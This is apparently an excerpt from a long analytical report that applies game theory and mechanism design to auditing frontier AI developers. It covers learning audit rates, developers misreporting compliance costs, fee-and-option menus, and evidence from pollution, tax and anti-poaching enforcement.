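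They describe the delay as a screen run by a third party, which holds back the follower's responses or passes them on in batches. For AI audits, a separate body could keep the compliance records and release them only every few years to whoever sets the audit rate. That body would still have to report dangerous violations immediately, so the screen could cover only the setting of audit rates.

### Games in which learning still pays

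Albert and colleagues argue that pricing is a special case. They study a leader that faces one follower of a fixed but unknown type. Both are equally patient, and the leader commits in advance to a policy that can depend on the follower's past responses. Albert and colleagues call learning effective if the leader treats some types differently because of their responses and earns more than it would from the best fixed policy.

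They prove that this is possible, given enough rounds, if two conditions hold. Under the leader's best fixed policy, some group of types must choose actions that no other type would choose, and the leader must prefer a different policy for that group. The leader can then play the best fixed policy in every round but the last, and switch in the last round if every earlier response was one of the group's actions. With enough rounds, another type would lose more by imitating the group in the earlier rounds than it could gain from the switch.

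In games with randomly drawn payoffs, the probability that these conditions fail shrinks in proportion to the number of types, under mild assumptions. In simulations with five actions on each side, the conditions held in 40 of 100 random games with two types and in 71 of 100 with five types. With five types and 15 follower actions, they held in 98 of 100. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so learning may also be effective in games where they fail.

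"Effective" can mean only a very small gain here, since the policy in the proof may improve only the last round. Some of the worked examples show larger gains. In a security game with one guard, two targets and two equally likely types of attacker, the best fixed policy stops half of all attacks, while the best policy that reacts to past attacks stops 59% on average over five rounds. Finding such policies is slow. With two types, ten leader actions and five follower actions, the exact calculation took about an hour for four rounds and didn't finish within three hours for five. The leader also has to know every type's payoffs and how common each type is. Albert and colleagues contrast their results with work by Balseiro, Kim and Russo, who found that a leader concerned only with the worst case gains nothing from reacting to past behaviour.

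In pricing, some type of buyer is always indifferent between buying and refusing at the best price, so every group shares some response with another. The same is true of an audit game with a single obligation. If developers have thresholds of 0.4 and 0.7 and the regulator audits at 0.7, the high-cost developer is indifferent between complying and skipping, so Albert and colleagues' conditions fail.

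Learning can still help the regulator in this game. Suppose the regulator announces an audit rate of 0.4 that will rise permanently to 0.7 after the first skipped test. A low-cost developer always complies. A high-cost developer gains $3 million by skipping once, but then faces a rate of 0.7 and has no reason to skip again. Complying for a while to look like a low-cost developer would gain it nothing, since a low audit rate benefits it only when it skips. If one developer in ten has high costs, this policy beats a fixed rate of 0.7 after 18 rounds.

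This works because the regulator pays for audits even when the developer complies, so identifying low-cost developers saves it money, whereas a seller pays nothing to post a price that the buyer refuses. But the figure of 18 rounds holds only if the regulator sees every skipped test. If it has to rely on audits with a detection rate of 0.5, a high-cost developer will skip five times on average before the audit rate rises, and the policy will take about 90 rounds to pay off.

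### When the developer can manipulate only so much

*Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (Güçlü, Bose and Başar, 2026) considers cases between a myopic follower and one that lies freely. The leader estimates the follower's type from noisy observations of its actions and uses the estimate to set incentives. The follower can depart from its best response to influence this estimate, but a manipulation budget, C, limits the expected sum of its squared departures over all T rounds.

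They prove that the leader's regret is of order C when the budget C lies between log T and T. With a smaller budget, ordinary noise keeps regret at about log T. With a larger one, regret grows in proportion to T, so the leader's average regret does not shrink to zero. The lower bound comes from imitation. If the leader could reliably tell two similar types apart, one of them would gain by copying the other, making the leader's estimate wrong. A simple estimate based on the average of all past observations achieves the best possible rate, and the leader can use it without knowing the budget.

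A little manipulation can help the leader. In one example, a crude learning rule estimates the follower's type at only 46% of its true value on average. The follower wants the leader to overestimate its type. With a very small manipulation budget, it raises the estimate to about 48%, and the leader's regret falls by about 0.3%. With a larger budget, the manipulated actions harm the leader more than the better estimate helps.

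This model suits a developer that chooses how much effort to put into safety, because it can deviate slightly from its best response, whereas a developer that either runs a test or skips it cannot. In the bisection example, lying at a rate of 0.25 costs the developer $1.5 million, and a single lie is enough to send the search in the wrong direction. It is also unclear what would impose a budget on a rich company, which could easily afford to run tests it would otherwise have skipped.

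### How patient are frontier developers?

Large AI companies plan years ahead and can study a published audit policy closely, so the assumption that they are myopic is hard to defend. Almost any established company would value next year at more than 53% of this year, which is all that the first deception requires. But the company's choice also depends on how long it expects the same game to last. If it thinks there is a 50% chance each year that new laws or technology will make the current audit rate irrelevant, and it also discounts money by 10% a year, then γ is only 0.45 and honest responses serve it better. Such changes would also soon make the regulator's estimate of the company's threshold useless.

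A developer seems much more likely to feign low costs than to pretend that it is beyond deterrence. To seem beyond deterrence, it has to break the law repeatedly while the regulator is watching. In the example above, audits would have an 87% chance of catching it at least once in those four rounds, and courts tend to punish repeat offenders more heavily. To feign low costs, it only has to obey the law for a while, which also improves its reputation.

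The No Learning Theorem probably fits these companies less well than its assumptions about patience suggest, because their compliance costs change from one model to the next. Albert and colleagues cite Battaglini's result that when a customer's type changes over time, the best long-term contract is no longer the same in every period. But changing costs also make deception easier to hide, because a developer that complies at 0.125 for a year and then starts skipping its tests can say that its new model is more expensive to test, and the regulator may be unable to disprove it.

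Developers have more reason to mislead the regulator when there are few of them. If a regulator set one audit rate for thousands of firms, no single firm's response would move it much, and few would find it worthwhile to influence it. With five developers, each has a noticeable effect on a common rate, and if each has its own rate, it controls that rate. A developer feigns low costs to bring its audit rate down, so the regulator can partly protect itself by lowering the rate very slowly after a clean record, while still raising it at once when it finds a violation.

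## Getting developers to reveal their costs

A patient developer misleads the regulator because its responses today affect how often it faces audits later. The regulator can avoid relying on these responses by offering developers a choice of terms that makes it in their interest to be honest about their costs. Economists call the study of such offers mechanism design.

### The revelation principle

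A mechanism is a set of rules that turns messages into an outcome. The messages might be bids in an auction or a developer's responses to a series of audit rates. In a direct mechanism, each participant reports its type, and the mechanism is incentive-compatible if nobody can gain by lying. According to the revelation principle, an incentive-compatible direct mechanism can produce any outcome that another mechanism produces in equilibrium.

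The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), a guide to the work behind that year's Nobel prize in economics, gives a short proof. Suppose that under some complicated scheme, a low-cost developer chooses to send one message and a high-cost developer chooses another. The regulator can instead ask the developer for its cost, and promise to treat each answer exactly as the old scheme treated the matching message. Each type of developer preferred its own message to the other's, so each now prefers to answer truthfully. Albert and colleagues' proof of the No Learning Theorem used the same step.

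A regulator looking for the best policy therefore only has to consider policies under which developers do best by reporting their costs truthfully. But it may have to make large concessions to give them that incentive. It also has to keep its promise about how it will use the reports, or the ratchet effect will return.

### The price of an honest answer

*Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982) works out what a regulator must offer a monopoly to get it to report its costs truthfully. The regulator sets the firm's price and subsidy according to the costs the firm reports. It chooses them to maximise expected welfare while ensuring that the firm never makes a loss and never gains by misreporting.

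*Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation* (Armstrong and Sappington, 2005) gives a version with two types of firm. Suppose each unit costs the firm either $4 or $6 to make, with equal probability, and customers buy 100 − 10p units at a price of p dollars. A regulator that knew the cost would set the price equal to it, leaving the firm no profit. If the regulator believed whatever the firm reported, a firm with a cost of $4 would report $6, sell 40 units at that price and make $80. To get an honest report, the regulator has to let this firm earn at least $80 when it reports $4.

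This profit is called an information rent. The firm keeps it only because the regulator doesn't know its type. With a low cost c_L and a high cost c_H, the rent is at least

(c_H − c_L) × Q(p_H),

where p_H is the price set for a firm that reports the high cost and Q(p_H) is the number of units it sells at that price.

The regulator can reduce the rent by making the high-cost report less attractive. If it cares only about customers, the best price for a firm that reports $6 is $8. The firm then sells only 20 units, and the rent falls to $40. The higher price destroys $20 of surplus when the firm's cost really is $6, but saves $40 of rent when it is $4. In general,

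p_H = c_H + (φ/(1 − φ)) × (1 − α) × (c_H − c_L),

where φ is the probability of a low cost and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight the regulator gives to the firm's profit.

An AI regulator would face a similar bill if it reimbursed developers for their tests. If it paid $8 million to every developer that claimed to need that much, a developer that needed only $2 million would make the same claim and keep $6 million. But the law can require developers to pay for their own tests, so the regulator can use other rewards, such as relief from part of the obligation.

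### A menu with two options

Suppose a low-cost developer saves $2 million by skipping its tests and a high-cost developer saves $8 million. The detection rate times the penalty, dF, is $10 million, as before, so the thresholds are 0.2 and 0.8. Without a menu, the regulator has to audit everyone with probability 0.8 to deter both types.

The regulator could instead let each developer choose between two options. Under option A, the developer must carry out the full tests and faces an audit rate of 0.6. Under option B, it pays a $5 million fee and may release its model without the tests, but only to a restricted group of users. For now, assume that the restriction itself costs the developer nothing. The table shows the average cost of each choice, in millions of dollars.

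| Choice | Low-cost developer | High-cost developer |
|---|---|---|
| Option A, doing the tests | 2 | 8 |
| Option A, skipping the tests | 6 | 6 |
| Option B | 5 | 5 |

The low-cost developer takes option A and does its tests. The high-cost developer would skip the tests under option A, but it prefers option B, which is $1 million cheaper. The regulator tells the two types apart in one round with no violations, whereas bisection led to four.

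To derive the general condition, write f for the fee and p for the audit rate under option A. A developer on option A pays c if it complies and p × dF on average if it doesn't, so it chooses the smaller amount. The low-cost developer takes option A and complies if c_L is no more than either f or p × dF. The high-cost developer takes option B if f is no more than either c_H or p × dF. Together, these conditions are

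c_L ≤ f ≤ min(c_H, p × dF),

with the developer breaking ties in the regulator's favour. At an audit rate of 0.6, any fee from $2 million to $6 million works. With a fee of $5 million, the regulator could lower the audit rate to 0.5.

So the regulator needs to set the fee between the two costs, but it doesn't need to know either cost exactly or which developer has which. If the fee is below $2 million, both developers take option B and neither runs the tests. If it is above $6 million, the high-cost developer takes option A and skips the tests.

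The same reasoning applies with more than two types. Developers whose costs are below the fee do the tests, those whose costs are above it pay the fee, and nobody breaks the rules as long as f is at most p × dF. Within that limit, a badly chosen fee leads to too little or too much testing, but not to violations. Choosing the fee well requires estimating how many developers have costs on each side of it and how much harm an untested restricted release does.

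Whether the menu is worth having depends on how much harm an untested restricted release does. Suppose an audit costs $1 million and half of developers have high costs. Auditing every developer with probability 0.8 costs an average of $0.8 million a round, while the menu's audits average $0.3 million because developers on option B don't need them. If an untested restricted release does more than $1 million of harm on average, the harm outweighs this saving, leaving aside the fee. In the running example, an untested full release does $50 million of harm, so the restriction would have to remove at least 98% of it. The better argument for the menu is that a high-cost developer no longer has to spend $8 million on tests.

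A regulator that knew this harm could set the fee equal to it without knowing anything about costs. Developers would then run the tests whenever the tests cost less than the harm they prevent. Armstrong and Sappington describe a similar scheme that Loeb and Magat proposed for monopolies in 1979. The regulator promises the firm a subsidy equal to the whole benefit to consumers, and the firm then chooses the right price by itself. The drawback is that the firm keeps the entire surplus.

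No menu can make up for weak penalties, because the fee can't exceed dF, the detection rate times the penalty, even if every developer on option A is certain to be audited. If the whole penalty is California's maximum fine of $1 million and the detection rate is 0.5, the highest workable fee is $0.5 million. Both developers in the example would pay it and skip the tests.

### Proposals for AI

In March 2026, the Harvard economist Roland Fryer proposed in *The Economics of Regulating AI* that companies choose between two regulatory tracks. On the first, a company opens itself fully to a certified auditor in return for lighter rules. On the second, it keeps its secrets but faces strict liability, which means it pays for any harm it causes even if it wasn't careless. Fryer argues that regulators often can't observe a developer's true costs, motives or daily conduct, and that uniform rules can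 backfire. He says he works with companies that dropped hiring algorithms because of the legal exposure, even though the algorithms made more meritocratic choices than people alone.

The private information here is how risky the company is. Suppose that opening up to the auditor costs any company $1 million, and that the auditor finds a risky company's problems half the time, which costs that company another $20 million. The audit track then costs a risky company $11 million on average. If it expects to pay $8 million in damages on the liability track, it prefers liability, while a safe company that expects to pay $2 million in damages prefers the audit. If the auditor found the problems only 30% of the time, the audit track would cost the risky company $7 million on average, and it would prefer the audit too.

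Fryer's scheme assumes that auditors are competent, that penalties match the true social cost, and that companies know how risky their systems are. Companies may not know this. The assumption about penalties is also doubtful for catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Fryer's article is an opinion piece and contains no formal proof.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model a developer and a regulator who don't know how much harm an AI system will do to the public. The developer is at least as optimistic as the regulator, but only the developer knows how optimistic it is. Making developers pay for actual harm doesn't work well, because an optimistic developer expects to pay little and releases too much. A tax on expected harm could correct for each developer's optimism if the regulator could observe that optimism. Because it can't,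 developers would feign pessimism to lower their tax.

The solution has two stages. If the expected harm is low enough, the regulator allows a full release immediately. Otherwise, it permits a test release to a limited number of users, then uses the results to decide whether to approve a wider release or order the developer to withdraw the system.

For example, suppose that a test on 10,000 users is certain to reveal the risk, and that with fewer users the chance of revealing it is proportional to the square root of their number. If knowing the risk is worth as much to the regulator as the expected loss on 10,000 users, the best test for the regulator has 2,500 users and a 50% chance of revealing the risk. A more optimistic developer, to whom knowing the risk is worth the expected loss on 15,000 users, would choose 5,625. If the regulator allows at most 2,500, this developer will use the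 whole allowance. So will any other developer at least as optimistic as the regulator, so the regulator doesn't need to know how optimistic each one is.

Guerreiro and colleagues prove that this policy achieves the best outcome, judged by the regulator's own beliefs, while a tax at a fixed rate per user generally doesn't. They assume that the regulator knows the benefit to users and how informative a test will be, and that everyone sees the results. They cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as an example of such a test. They stress that these tests produce new information about risk and don't sort developers by type. Their model has no private compliance costs, so it offers a way to manage uncertain harm without learning c.

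*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) examines when a menu of licences can keep every non-compliant AI provider out of a market and every compliant one in. Each provider knows how its system behaves, but the regulator sees only the system's results on a limited set of test cases. The provider pays an entry fee and chooses a licence, which sets how much it may earn for each possible result. In one experiment, the fee is 15 and the most a licence can pay is 250. If a licence pays 250 for passing a test and nothing for failing, a non-compliant provider that passes at most 6% of the time expects to earn at most 15, so it gains nothing by entering.

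A perfect menu provably exists if and only if the non-compliant systems form what mathematicians call a credal set. The main requirement is that any random mixture of non-compliant systems must also be non-compliant. To see why, suppose a rule requires 80% accuracy on both medical and legal questions. One model scores 95% on medicine and 70% on law, and another scores the reverse, so both fail. A provider that sends each question to one of the two at random scores 82.5% on both subjects and passes. Under any licence, the mixture's expected earnings are the average of the two models' earnings. If neither model can recover the entry fee, the mixture can't either, even though it meets the rule.

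No menu can therefore enforce this rule perfectly, although one could enforce a minimum average score. The regulator could also exclude all such mixtures, but it would then turn away some compliant providers. Singh and colleagues assume that providers know their own systems, maximise expected profit and don't affect one another. The regulator must also be able to limit what a provider earns, which is a much greater power than any current AI law grants. Their model, like Guerreiro and colleagues', leaves out the cost of complying, so the licences reveal whether a system meets the standard but not what it would cost to make it do so.

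Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that legislatures struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones, and that leaving this to industry is undemocratic. They propose that developers buy regulatory services in a market. A developer's choice of service might reveal something about its compliance costs, though low-cost and high-cost developers might both choose the most lenient one.

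### Observable signs of cost

A regulator may be able to predict costs from what it already sees, such as a developer's computing power, the size of its testing staff or its past audits. *Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games*, by Balcan and colleagues, gives a way to learn how these signals relate to costs, starting from a set of candidate rules that includes the true one.

For example, suppose the regulator has ten candidate rules for predicting which releases have a threshold of 0.2 and which have one of 0.8. It can avoid causing any violations by auditing at 0.8 whenever any remaining rule predicts a threshold of 0.8, and discarding rules that prove wrong. Each time it audits at 0.8 unnecessarily, it wastes $0.6 million but eliminates at least one rule, so the total waste is at most nine times that, or $5.4 million.

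Balcan and colleagues also study a leader that starts with a set of past cases, each pairing signals with a type. If new cases come from the same source and the set is large enough, the leader can choose nearly optimal policies with high probability.

Both types comply at 0.8, so compliance doesn't reveal a developer's type, and the regulator still has to find it out after each round. Earlier results showed that this feedback can make an otherwise hopeless learning problem manageable. A developer's choice from the menu would provide some of it, and so would an audit of its accounts.

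The rule that links signals to types also has to stay accurate when developers have a reason to fake the signals. If a large testing staff led to fewer audits, a high-cost developer could retitle some of its engineers "safety testers". A developer's computing use is probably harder to fake, particularly if outsiders verify it.

### Self-reports backed by audits

The regulator could also ask developers what their tests cost and check some of the answers. *Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing* (Baron and Besanko, 1984) adds such checks to the regulation of a firm whose costs are private. Under the best policy, the regulator audits firms that report high costs and orders a refund to customers if the true costs turn out lower than the report implied. An AI regulator that exempted developers with expensive tests would likewise need to audit the ones that claimed the exemption.

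*Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) studies a planner that can neither charge nor fine anyone and doesn't know how participants' values are distributed. In each of T rounds, K participants report how much they value a resource, and the planner gives it to one of them. The planner can then pay for an audit that reveals the winner's true value, but can't take the resource back. An AI regulator might similarly have one fast-track review to award each quarter and ask developers how much a delay would cost them.

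The planner can punish a liar only by treating it worse in later rounds, but deterring lies this way may take few audits. Suppose the planner excludes anyone it catches from all later rounds, and each of those rounds is worth as much to a participant as a successful lie. Then a 1% chance of an audit is enough to deter a lie with 100 rounds left, and a 10% chance is enough with ten left. Over 1,000 rounds, the planner would expect to run about 7.5 audits, though nothing deters a lie in the final round.

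Dai and colleagues study a harder problem, because the planner has to use reports that participants may distort to estimate how often each would win the resource if everyone were honest. Their mechanism lets participants flag estimates that look biased, and they prove that doing so is in the participants' interest. With K participants and T rounds, the total loss from giving the resource to the wrong participant is at most of order K², however many rounds there are, and the expected number of audits is at most of order K³ log T. These are guarantees for very long games. With five developers and 20 rounds, K³ log T is about 375 before any constants, far more than the number of rounds.

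The revelation principle doesn't solve this problem. For any known distribution of values, there is a mechanism that makes honest reporting optimal, but Dai and colleagues explain that no single mechanism does so for every distribution. They instead describe an equilibrium in which the allocation is nearly efficient even if some reports aren't truthful.

An audit of accounts could confirm what a developer spent on staff and computing, but not what a delay would have cost it. The regulator might get more honest answers about the cost of delay by giving the developer a reason to understate it as well as a reason to exaggerate it. Armstrong and Sappington call these countervailing incentives. In the earlier example of a company with $10 billion in annual sales, suppose the developer claims that a two-week delay will cost it $38 million instead of $3.8 million. It is then also claiming that its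 new model will bring in $1 billion a year instead of $100 million. If the regulator charged the developer 1% of those expected sales, exaggerating would cost it an extra $9 million.

### Few companies, rivals and the law

A regulator can't learn much about the distribution of costs from only a handful of frontier developers, and the best policy can be very sensitive to that distribution. In the monopoly example, if three firms in five have low costs, the price for a firm that reports high costs should be $9. If four in five do, the formula gives $14, which is more than any customer would pay, so the regulator would rather have high-cost firms close. Reclassifying one firm out of five can therefore decide whether another stays in business. But having few developers may also help the regulator. An earlier version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) cites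 work by Callander and Li showing that more competition weakens a regulator's ability to get reliable information from firms that know more than it does.

Competition causes a second problem, because a developer's costs depend on what its rivals do. Suppose full testing costs a developer $2 million if its rivals also test, but $6 million if they release immediately and take its customers. Under the menu above, if everyone else chooses option A, a developer prefers A, which costs it $2 million instead of $5 million. If everyone else chooses option B, it prefers B, which costs $5 million instead of $6 million. The same menu could therefore lead the same companies either to all test or to all refuse.

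The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out that the revelation principle doesn't deal with multiple equilibria like these. It guarantees that a good equilibrium exists, but not that participants will reach it. In this example, the regulator could raise the fee to $6.5 million and the audit rate to 0.7. These developers would then test regardless of what their rivals did, while a developer whose tests always cost $8 million would still choose option B.

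The law may not allow such a fee. In *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, Amador and Bagwell (2022) note that regulators often lack the authority to tax or subsidize firms. They study Baron and Myerson's problem without taxes or subsidies and find conditions under which the best policy is a simple price cap. In some cases, the best cap is low enough to drive the highest-cost firms out of the market.

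An AI regulator that couldn't charge a fee would have to make option B unattractive through the restriction alone, such as a limit on the number of users. But a developer whose tests are expensive because it would lose many sales during a delay would also lose many sales under the limit. If the limit cost the low-cost developer $1 million and the high-cost developer $7 million, each would choose the option meant for the other. The low-cost developer would choose option B to avoid $2 million of tests. The high-cost developer would choose option A and skip its tests, because skipping them would cost it $6 million on average.

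A menu is easier to defend as equal treatment than audit rates based on staffing or computing power, because every developer gets the same offer. But with only five developers, an option that allows untested releases for $5 million may appeal to just one, and that developer's competitors could reasonably call it a private exemption.

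## How much data regulators have: other industries and frontier AI

A regulator that offers developers a menu still needs some idea of how their costs are distributed, or it will set the wrong fee. In other industries, researchers have estimated similar costs by observing how companies respond to inspections and fines. They could observe hundreds or thousands of companies, while an AI regulator has perhaps ten.

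### Factories and their inspectors

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment close to the audit game. The pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat agreed to inspect a random half of 960 industrial plants more often. Each of these plants would get one certain inspection in the first quarter of each year and have a 0.66 chance of another in each of the next three quarters, according to a summary of the same name by J-PAL, the research network behind the trial. That comes to about three inspections a year, compared with an average of about 1.2 at the same plants in the year before the study.

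Compliance rose only slightly. Duflo and colleagues think the extra inspections went to the wrong plants, because random visits found fewer extreme violators than visits the regulator chose. When the regulator chose which plants to visit, it inspected half of them less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen this way reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the regulator has poor information about pollution.

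In a survey described in a supplement to their study, Duflo and colleagues asked plants to list their pollution equipment and what they had paid for it. The researchers spread each purchase over ten years at 20% interest, so equipment worth 1 million rupees counts as about 239,000 rupees a year. They then used the regulator's files to see when plants bought equipment. A plant that buys a filter after a warning presumably expects that ignoring the warning would cost it more. In terms of the audit game, the researchers measured the compliance cost, c, and used the plants' responses to learn about the penalty, whereas an AI regulator knows neither.

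The files needed some interpretation. In one case, the regulator and a plant exchanged 13 moves between September 2008 and June 2009. The regulator twice ordered the plant to close, and the plant installed equipment and later changed its production process. Three of the plant's six moves are recorded as "ignore" only because the files contained no reply. Silence from an AI developer would be just as ambiguous, since the developer may have fixed a problem without telling anyone. The survey also missed 18% of the plants, mostly because they had closed. If they closed because compliance was too expensive, the survey understates costs.

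The United States has far more data. In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) studied how the Environmental Protection Agency enforces clean air rules. The agency inspects repeat offenders more often and fines them more heavily, particularly those it labels "high priority violators". According to a 2019 draft by Blundell and colleagues, the data cover 107,705 plants from 2007 to 2013, with more than 2.3 million quarterly observations.

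| Plant's status | Chance of an inspection in a quarter | Average fine per quarter | Quarters in which plants invest in cleaner equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| In compliance | 8.5% | $40 | Not counted |
| Regular violator | 23.4% | $610 | 4.9% |
| High priority violator | 39.6% | $8,050 | 17.5% |

To infer costs from this behaviour, Blundell and colleagues calculated how plants with many different combinations of costs would respond to the EPA's policy, then looked for the mix of plants that best reproduced the investments in the data. It helped that EPA regions enforce the rules differently, so similar plants faced different incentives. In the draft, 96% of plants have investment costs equivalent to a fine of $218,000 to $450,000. The estimates are in fines because, as in the audit game, researchers can infer costs from responses only relative to the penalty.

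The method assumes that plants are patient. In a simpler version of the model, where all plants have the same costs, an investment costs as much as a $480,000 fine, and being a high priority violator costs as much as a $10,900 fine each quarter. Adding the average fine brings the cost of being a high priority violator to about $19,000 a quarter, so a plant would need 25 quarters to recover the investment from these savings alone. A plant that ignored future savings would never invest. If real plants are less patient than Blundell and colleagues assume, the same behaviour implies that investments cost them less than the model estimates. The model also assumes that plants and the regulator discover violations at the same time, which rules out the hidden violations that make an AI regulator's job difficult.

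The published paper estimates that without escalation, pollution damage would rise by 164% if total fines stayed the same, and that keeping pollution at its current level would require 519% more in fines. Escalation may help partly by sorting plants by their costs. EPA policy doesn't allow penalties to depend on what the agency believes about a plant's underlying costs, but under escalation a plant with low costs may invest early, while one with high costs waits until fines rise.

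### Taxpayers and poachers

Tax agencies can tell individual taxpayers how likely they are to be audited. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes a Danish experiment in which the tax agency selected more than 40,000 taxpayers, thoroughly audited a random half and left the rest alone. The next year it sent letters telling some of them that they would certainly be audited and others that half of the people who received the letter would be. The letters led people to report more of the income that only they could report. There was already almost no evasion on income that employers and banks had reported to the agency.

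The letters resemble the announced rates in the audit game, and the experiment works only if people believe them. Each person received at most one letter, so the agency could learn how a large population responds to a rate of 0.5 or 1, but not any one taxpayer's threshold. An agency with 40,000 taxpayers hardly needs to know individual thresholds, but a regulator with ten developers probably needs to know them.

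Wildlife rangers have the opposite problem, since they don't know who the poachers are. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2020) tested a patrol-planning system called PAWS in Uganda and Cambodia. PAWS uses past patrol records to predict where rangers are likely to find snares. In field tests, rangers who weren't told the predictions found more poaching in the areas PAWS had rated high-risk.

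PAWS makes these predictions without estimating what a poacher gains from a snare. It has to assume that poachers will behave much as they did before, even after the patrols move. It also has to allow for snares that rangers missed, so it gives less weight to a record of no poaching if the patrol was short. In the sparsest data, only about one record in 200 showed any poaching, so the system needs thousands of records to learn anything. An AI regulator has no such archive, so it can't avoid estimating compliance costs in the same way.

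### Ten developers and five years

According to a legal analysis on JD Supra, few companies have publicly disclosed crossing California's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. Ten covered developers is therefore a working figure, not an official count. The number may grow, because California's proposed AB 1 would cover more companies (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*).

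Combining records from California, New York and Illinois would add less data than it seems, because their laws mostly regulate the same few companies. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws.

If ten developers each make one decision a year, as with an annual audit like Illinois's, five years produce 50 observations. The table shows the formulas from earlier sections evaluated at T = 50. A loss of 1 is the worst possible result in a round. Rows that depend on types assume three of them, and the regulator decides only whether to audit, except in the rows for two obligations and for 8-bit payoffs.

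| What the regulator knows and sees | Formula | Regret after 50 rounds | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the possible payoffs, sees types | √(2T) | 10 | 0.20 |
| Knows no costs, sees responses, one obligation | T^(2/3) | 14 | 0.27 |
| Knows the possible payoffs, sees responses | K√T | 21 | 0.42 |
| Knows no costs, sees responses, two obligations | 2 × T^(3/4) | 38 | 0.75 |
| Knows no payoffs, sees types | K²√T | 64 | No guarantee |
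| Knows no payoffs, sees responses, 8-bit payoffs | 2^(2L), a lower bound | Takes about 65,000 rounds to apply | – |

Total regret can't exceed 50 in 50 rounds, so a bound of 64 doesn't rule out even the worst result, though the regulator might do better. Bollini and colleagues' bound also has a second term, which the table leaves out.

These formulas all drop constants and logarithmic factors, which matter a lot when T is only 50. A standard version of the Exp3 algorithm, choosing between N audit rates, has regret of at most √(2NT ln N). With four rates, this bound is about 24, or 0.47 a round instead of 0.27.

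In the running example, where the worst round loses about $50 million, even 0.27 is more than $13 million a round, while auditing every release costs $1 million a round. On these numbers, a regulator that wants the best guarantee should audit every release and not experiment at all. The earlier formula for a grid of N audit rates, kT/N + √(NT), supports the same conclusion. Over 50 rounds, it gives a regret of 10.5 with two rates. With a single rate of 1, the regulator has nothing to learn, so only the first term remains and the regret is 1.

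The last row needs caution because the constant in the exponent mentioned earlier could make the true bound tiny at eight bits. Bollini and colleagues count the bits in both the numerator and denominator of each payoff, so 0.4, written as 2/5, takes five bits. Eight-bit payoffs are therefore quite coarse, yet 2^(2L) is already 65,536, which ten developers would take more than 6,500 years to reach.

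The triangle version of the same game has no hidden constants. If the small triangle's sides are 0.02 of the full range, it could be in any of 2,500 places, and 50 rounds can check at most 300 of them, so the regulator would have at most a 12% chance of ever seeing a developer comply. As before, ordinary compliance costs are unlikely to produce such a game.

Even an easy problem can require more than 50 observations. In the earlier example with thresholds of 0.4 and 0.7, the lower audit rate was better only if fewer than one developer in 160 had high costs. To be 95% confident of that, a regulator auditing at 0.4 would need about 480 rounds in a row without a skipped test. At ten rounds a year, this would take 48 years. If the regulator catches only one violation in five, it would need about 2,400 rounds in a row without finding one.

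### More rounds from the same companies

Regulators could get more data by counting each model release as a round. The analysis on JD Supra cites a projection of about 30 models above California's threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. With 200 rounds, the T^(2/3) bound gives an average regret of 0.17, and the K²√T bound gives 0.64 for three types. The K²√T bound is informative only when T exceeds K⁴, which is 81 rounds for three types and 625 for five.

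These rounds would not be independent, though. A company's next model often reuses the tests, staff and schedule of the last one, so if the company skipped its tests in March it will probably skip them in June. Suppose the regulator wants to know what share of decisions in the whole industry comply at a given audit rate. If it has n observations, r from each developer, and the correlation between two responses from the same developer is ρ, they are worth about

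n / (1 + (r − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, the 50 observations are worth about 17. Collecting 100 observations from each developer, or 1,000 in all, raises this only to about 20. Only more developers would help much.

Repeated observations are more useful for finding one developer's threshold, if it doesn't change. Five rounds of bisection narrow the threshold to a range 1/32 wide. But if all ten developers had the costs in the running example, bisection would lead to 20 violations and cost about $988 million, compared with $50 million for auditing everyone every time.

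Another option is to count each obligation separately. If the law imposes four obligations, 50 observations become 200. But each obligation has its own threshold, so the regulator has to learn 40 thresholds instead of ten, still with five observations of each. A company's responses to different obligations are also linked, since one that is late with a launch may cut short its safety tests and its security work in the same week.

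Continuous audits would produce the most records. Evaluators who spent 250 days a year at each of ten developers could write 2,500 daily reports, but most would describe a decision the developer had already made, because companies don't decide every day whether to test a model. The audit rate would also always be near 1, so regulators would learn very little about how developers behave when it is 0.4. The Gujarat experiment and the EPA data were informative because similar plants faced different levels of scrutiny.

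The regulator may also have fewer rounds than it seems. If it announces one rate a year for all ten developers, Personnat and colleagues would count five years as five rounds with ten followers each, not as 50 rounds. Their bound for known payoffs and type feedback is then about √(2 × 5), or 3.2 out of a possible 5. They allow the developers' types to be correlated within a round, which suits an industry where one company's release puts pressure on all the others. But they assume that each round's types are a fresh draw from the same distribution, and a two-year competitive race would violate that assumption.

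### Costs that change while the regulator learns

The Gujarat study could assume that a filter lasts ten years. Frontier AI is unlikely to stay the same for that long, and a developer's compliance costs could rise or fall.

AI should make some compliance work cheaper. The law professor Paul Ohm expects automation to bring the cost of complying with most regulations close to zero, though *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* predicts that larger costs than that will remain.

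In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compare auditing in nine industries and argue that auditors of advanced AI need flexible capacity, because AI progress keeps adding dangerous capabilities to test for. They estimate that public bodies in large jurisdictions might need hundreds of staff. Safety rules that grow and change can also raise an industry's costs. According to *Automated Compliance*, such rules account for a large share of the increase in nuclear power's costs, and extra quality requirements make up an estimated 41% of what a nuclear plant pays for steel.

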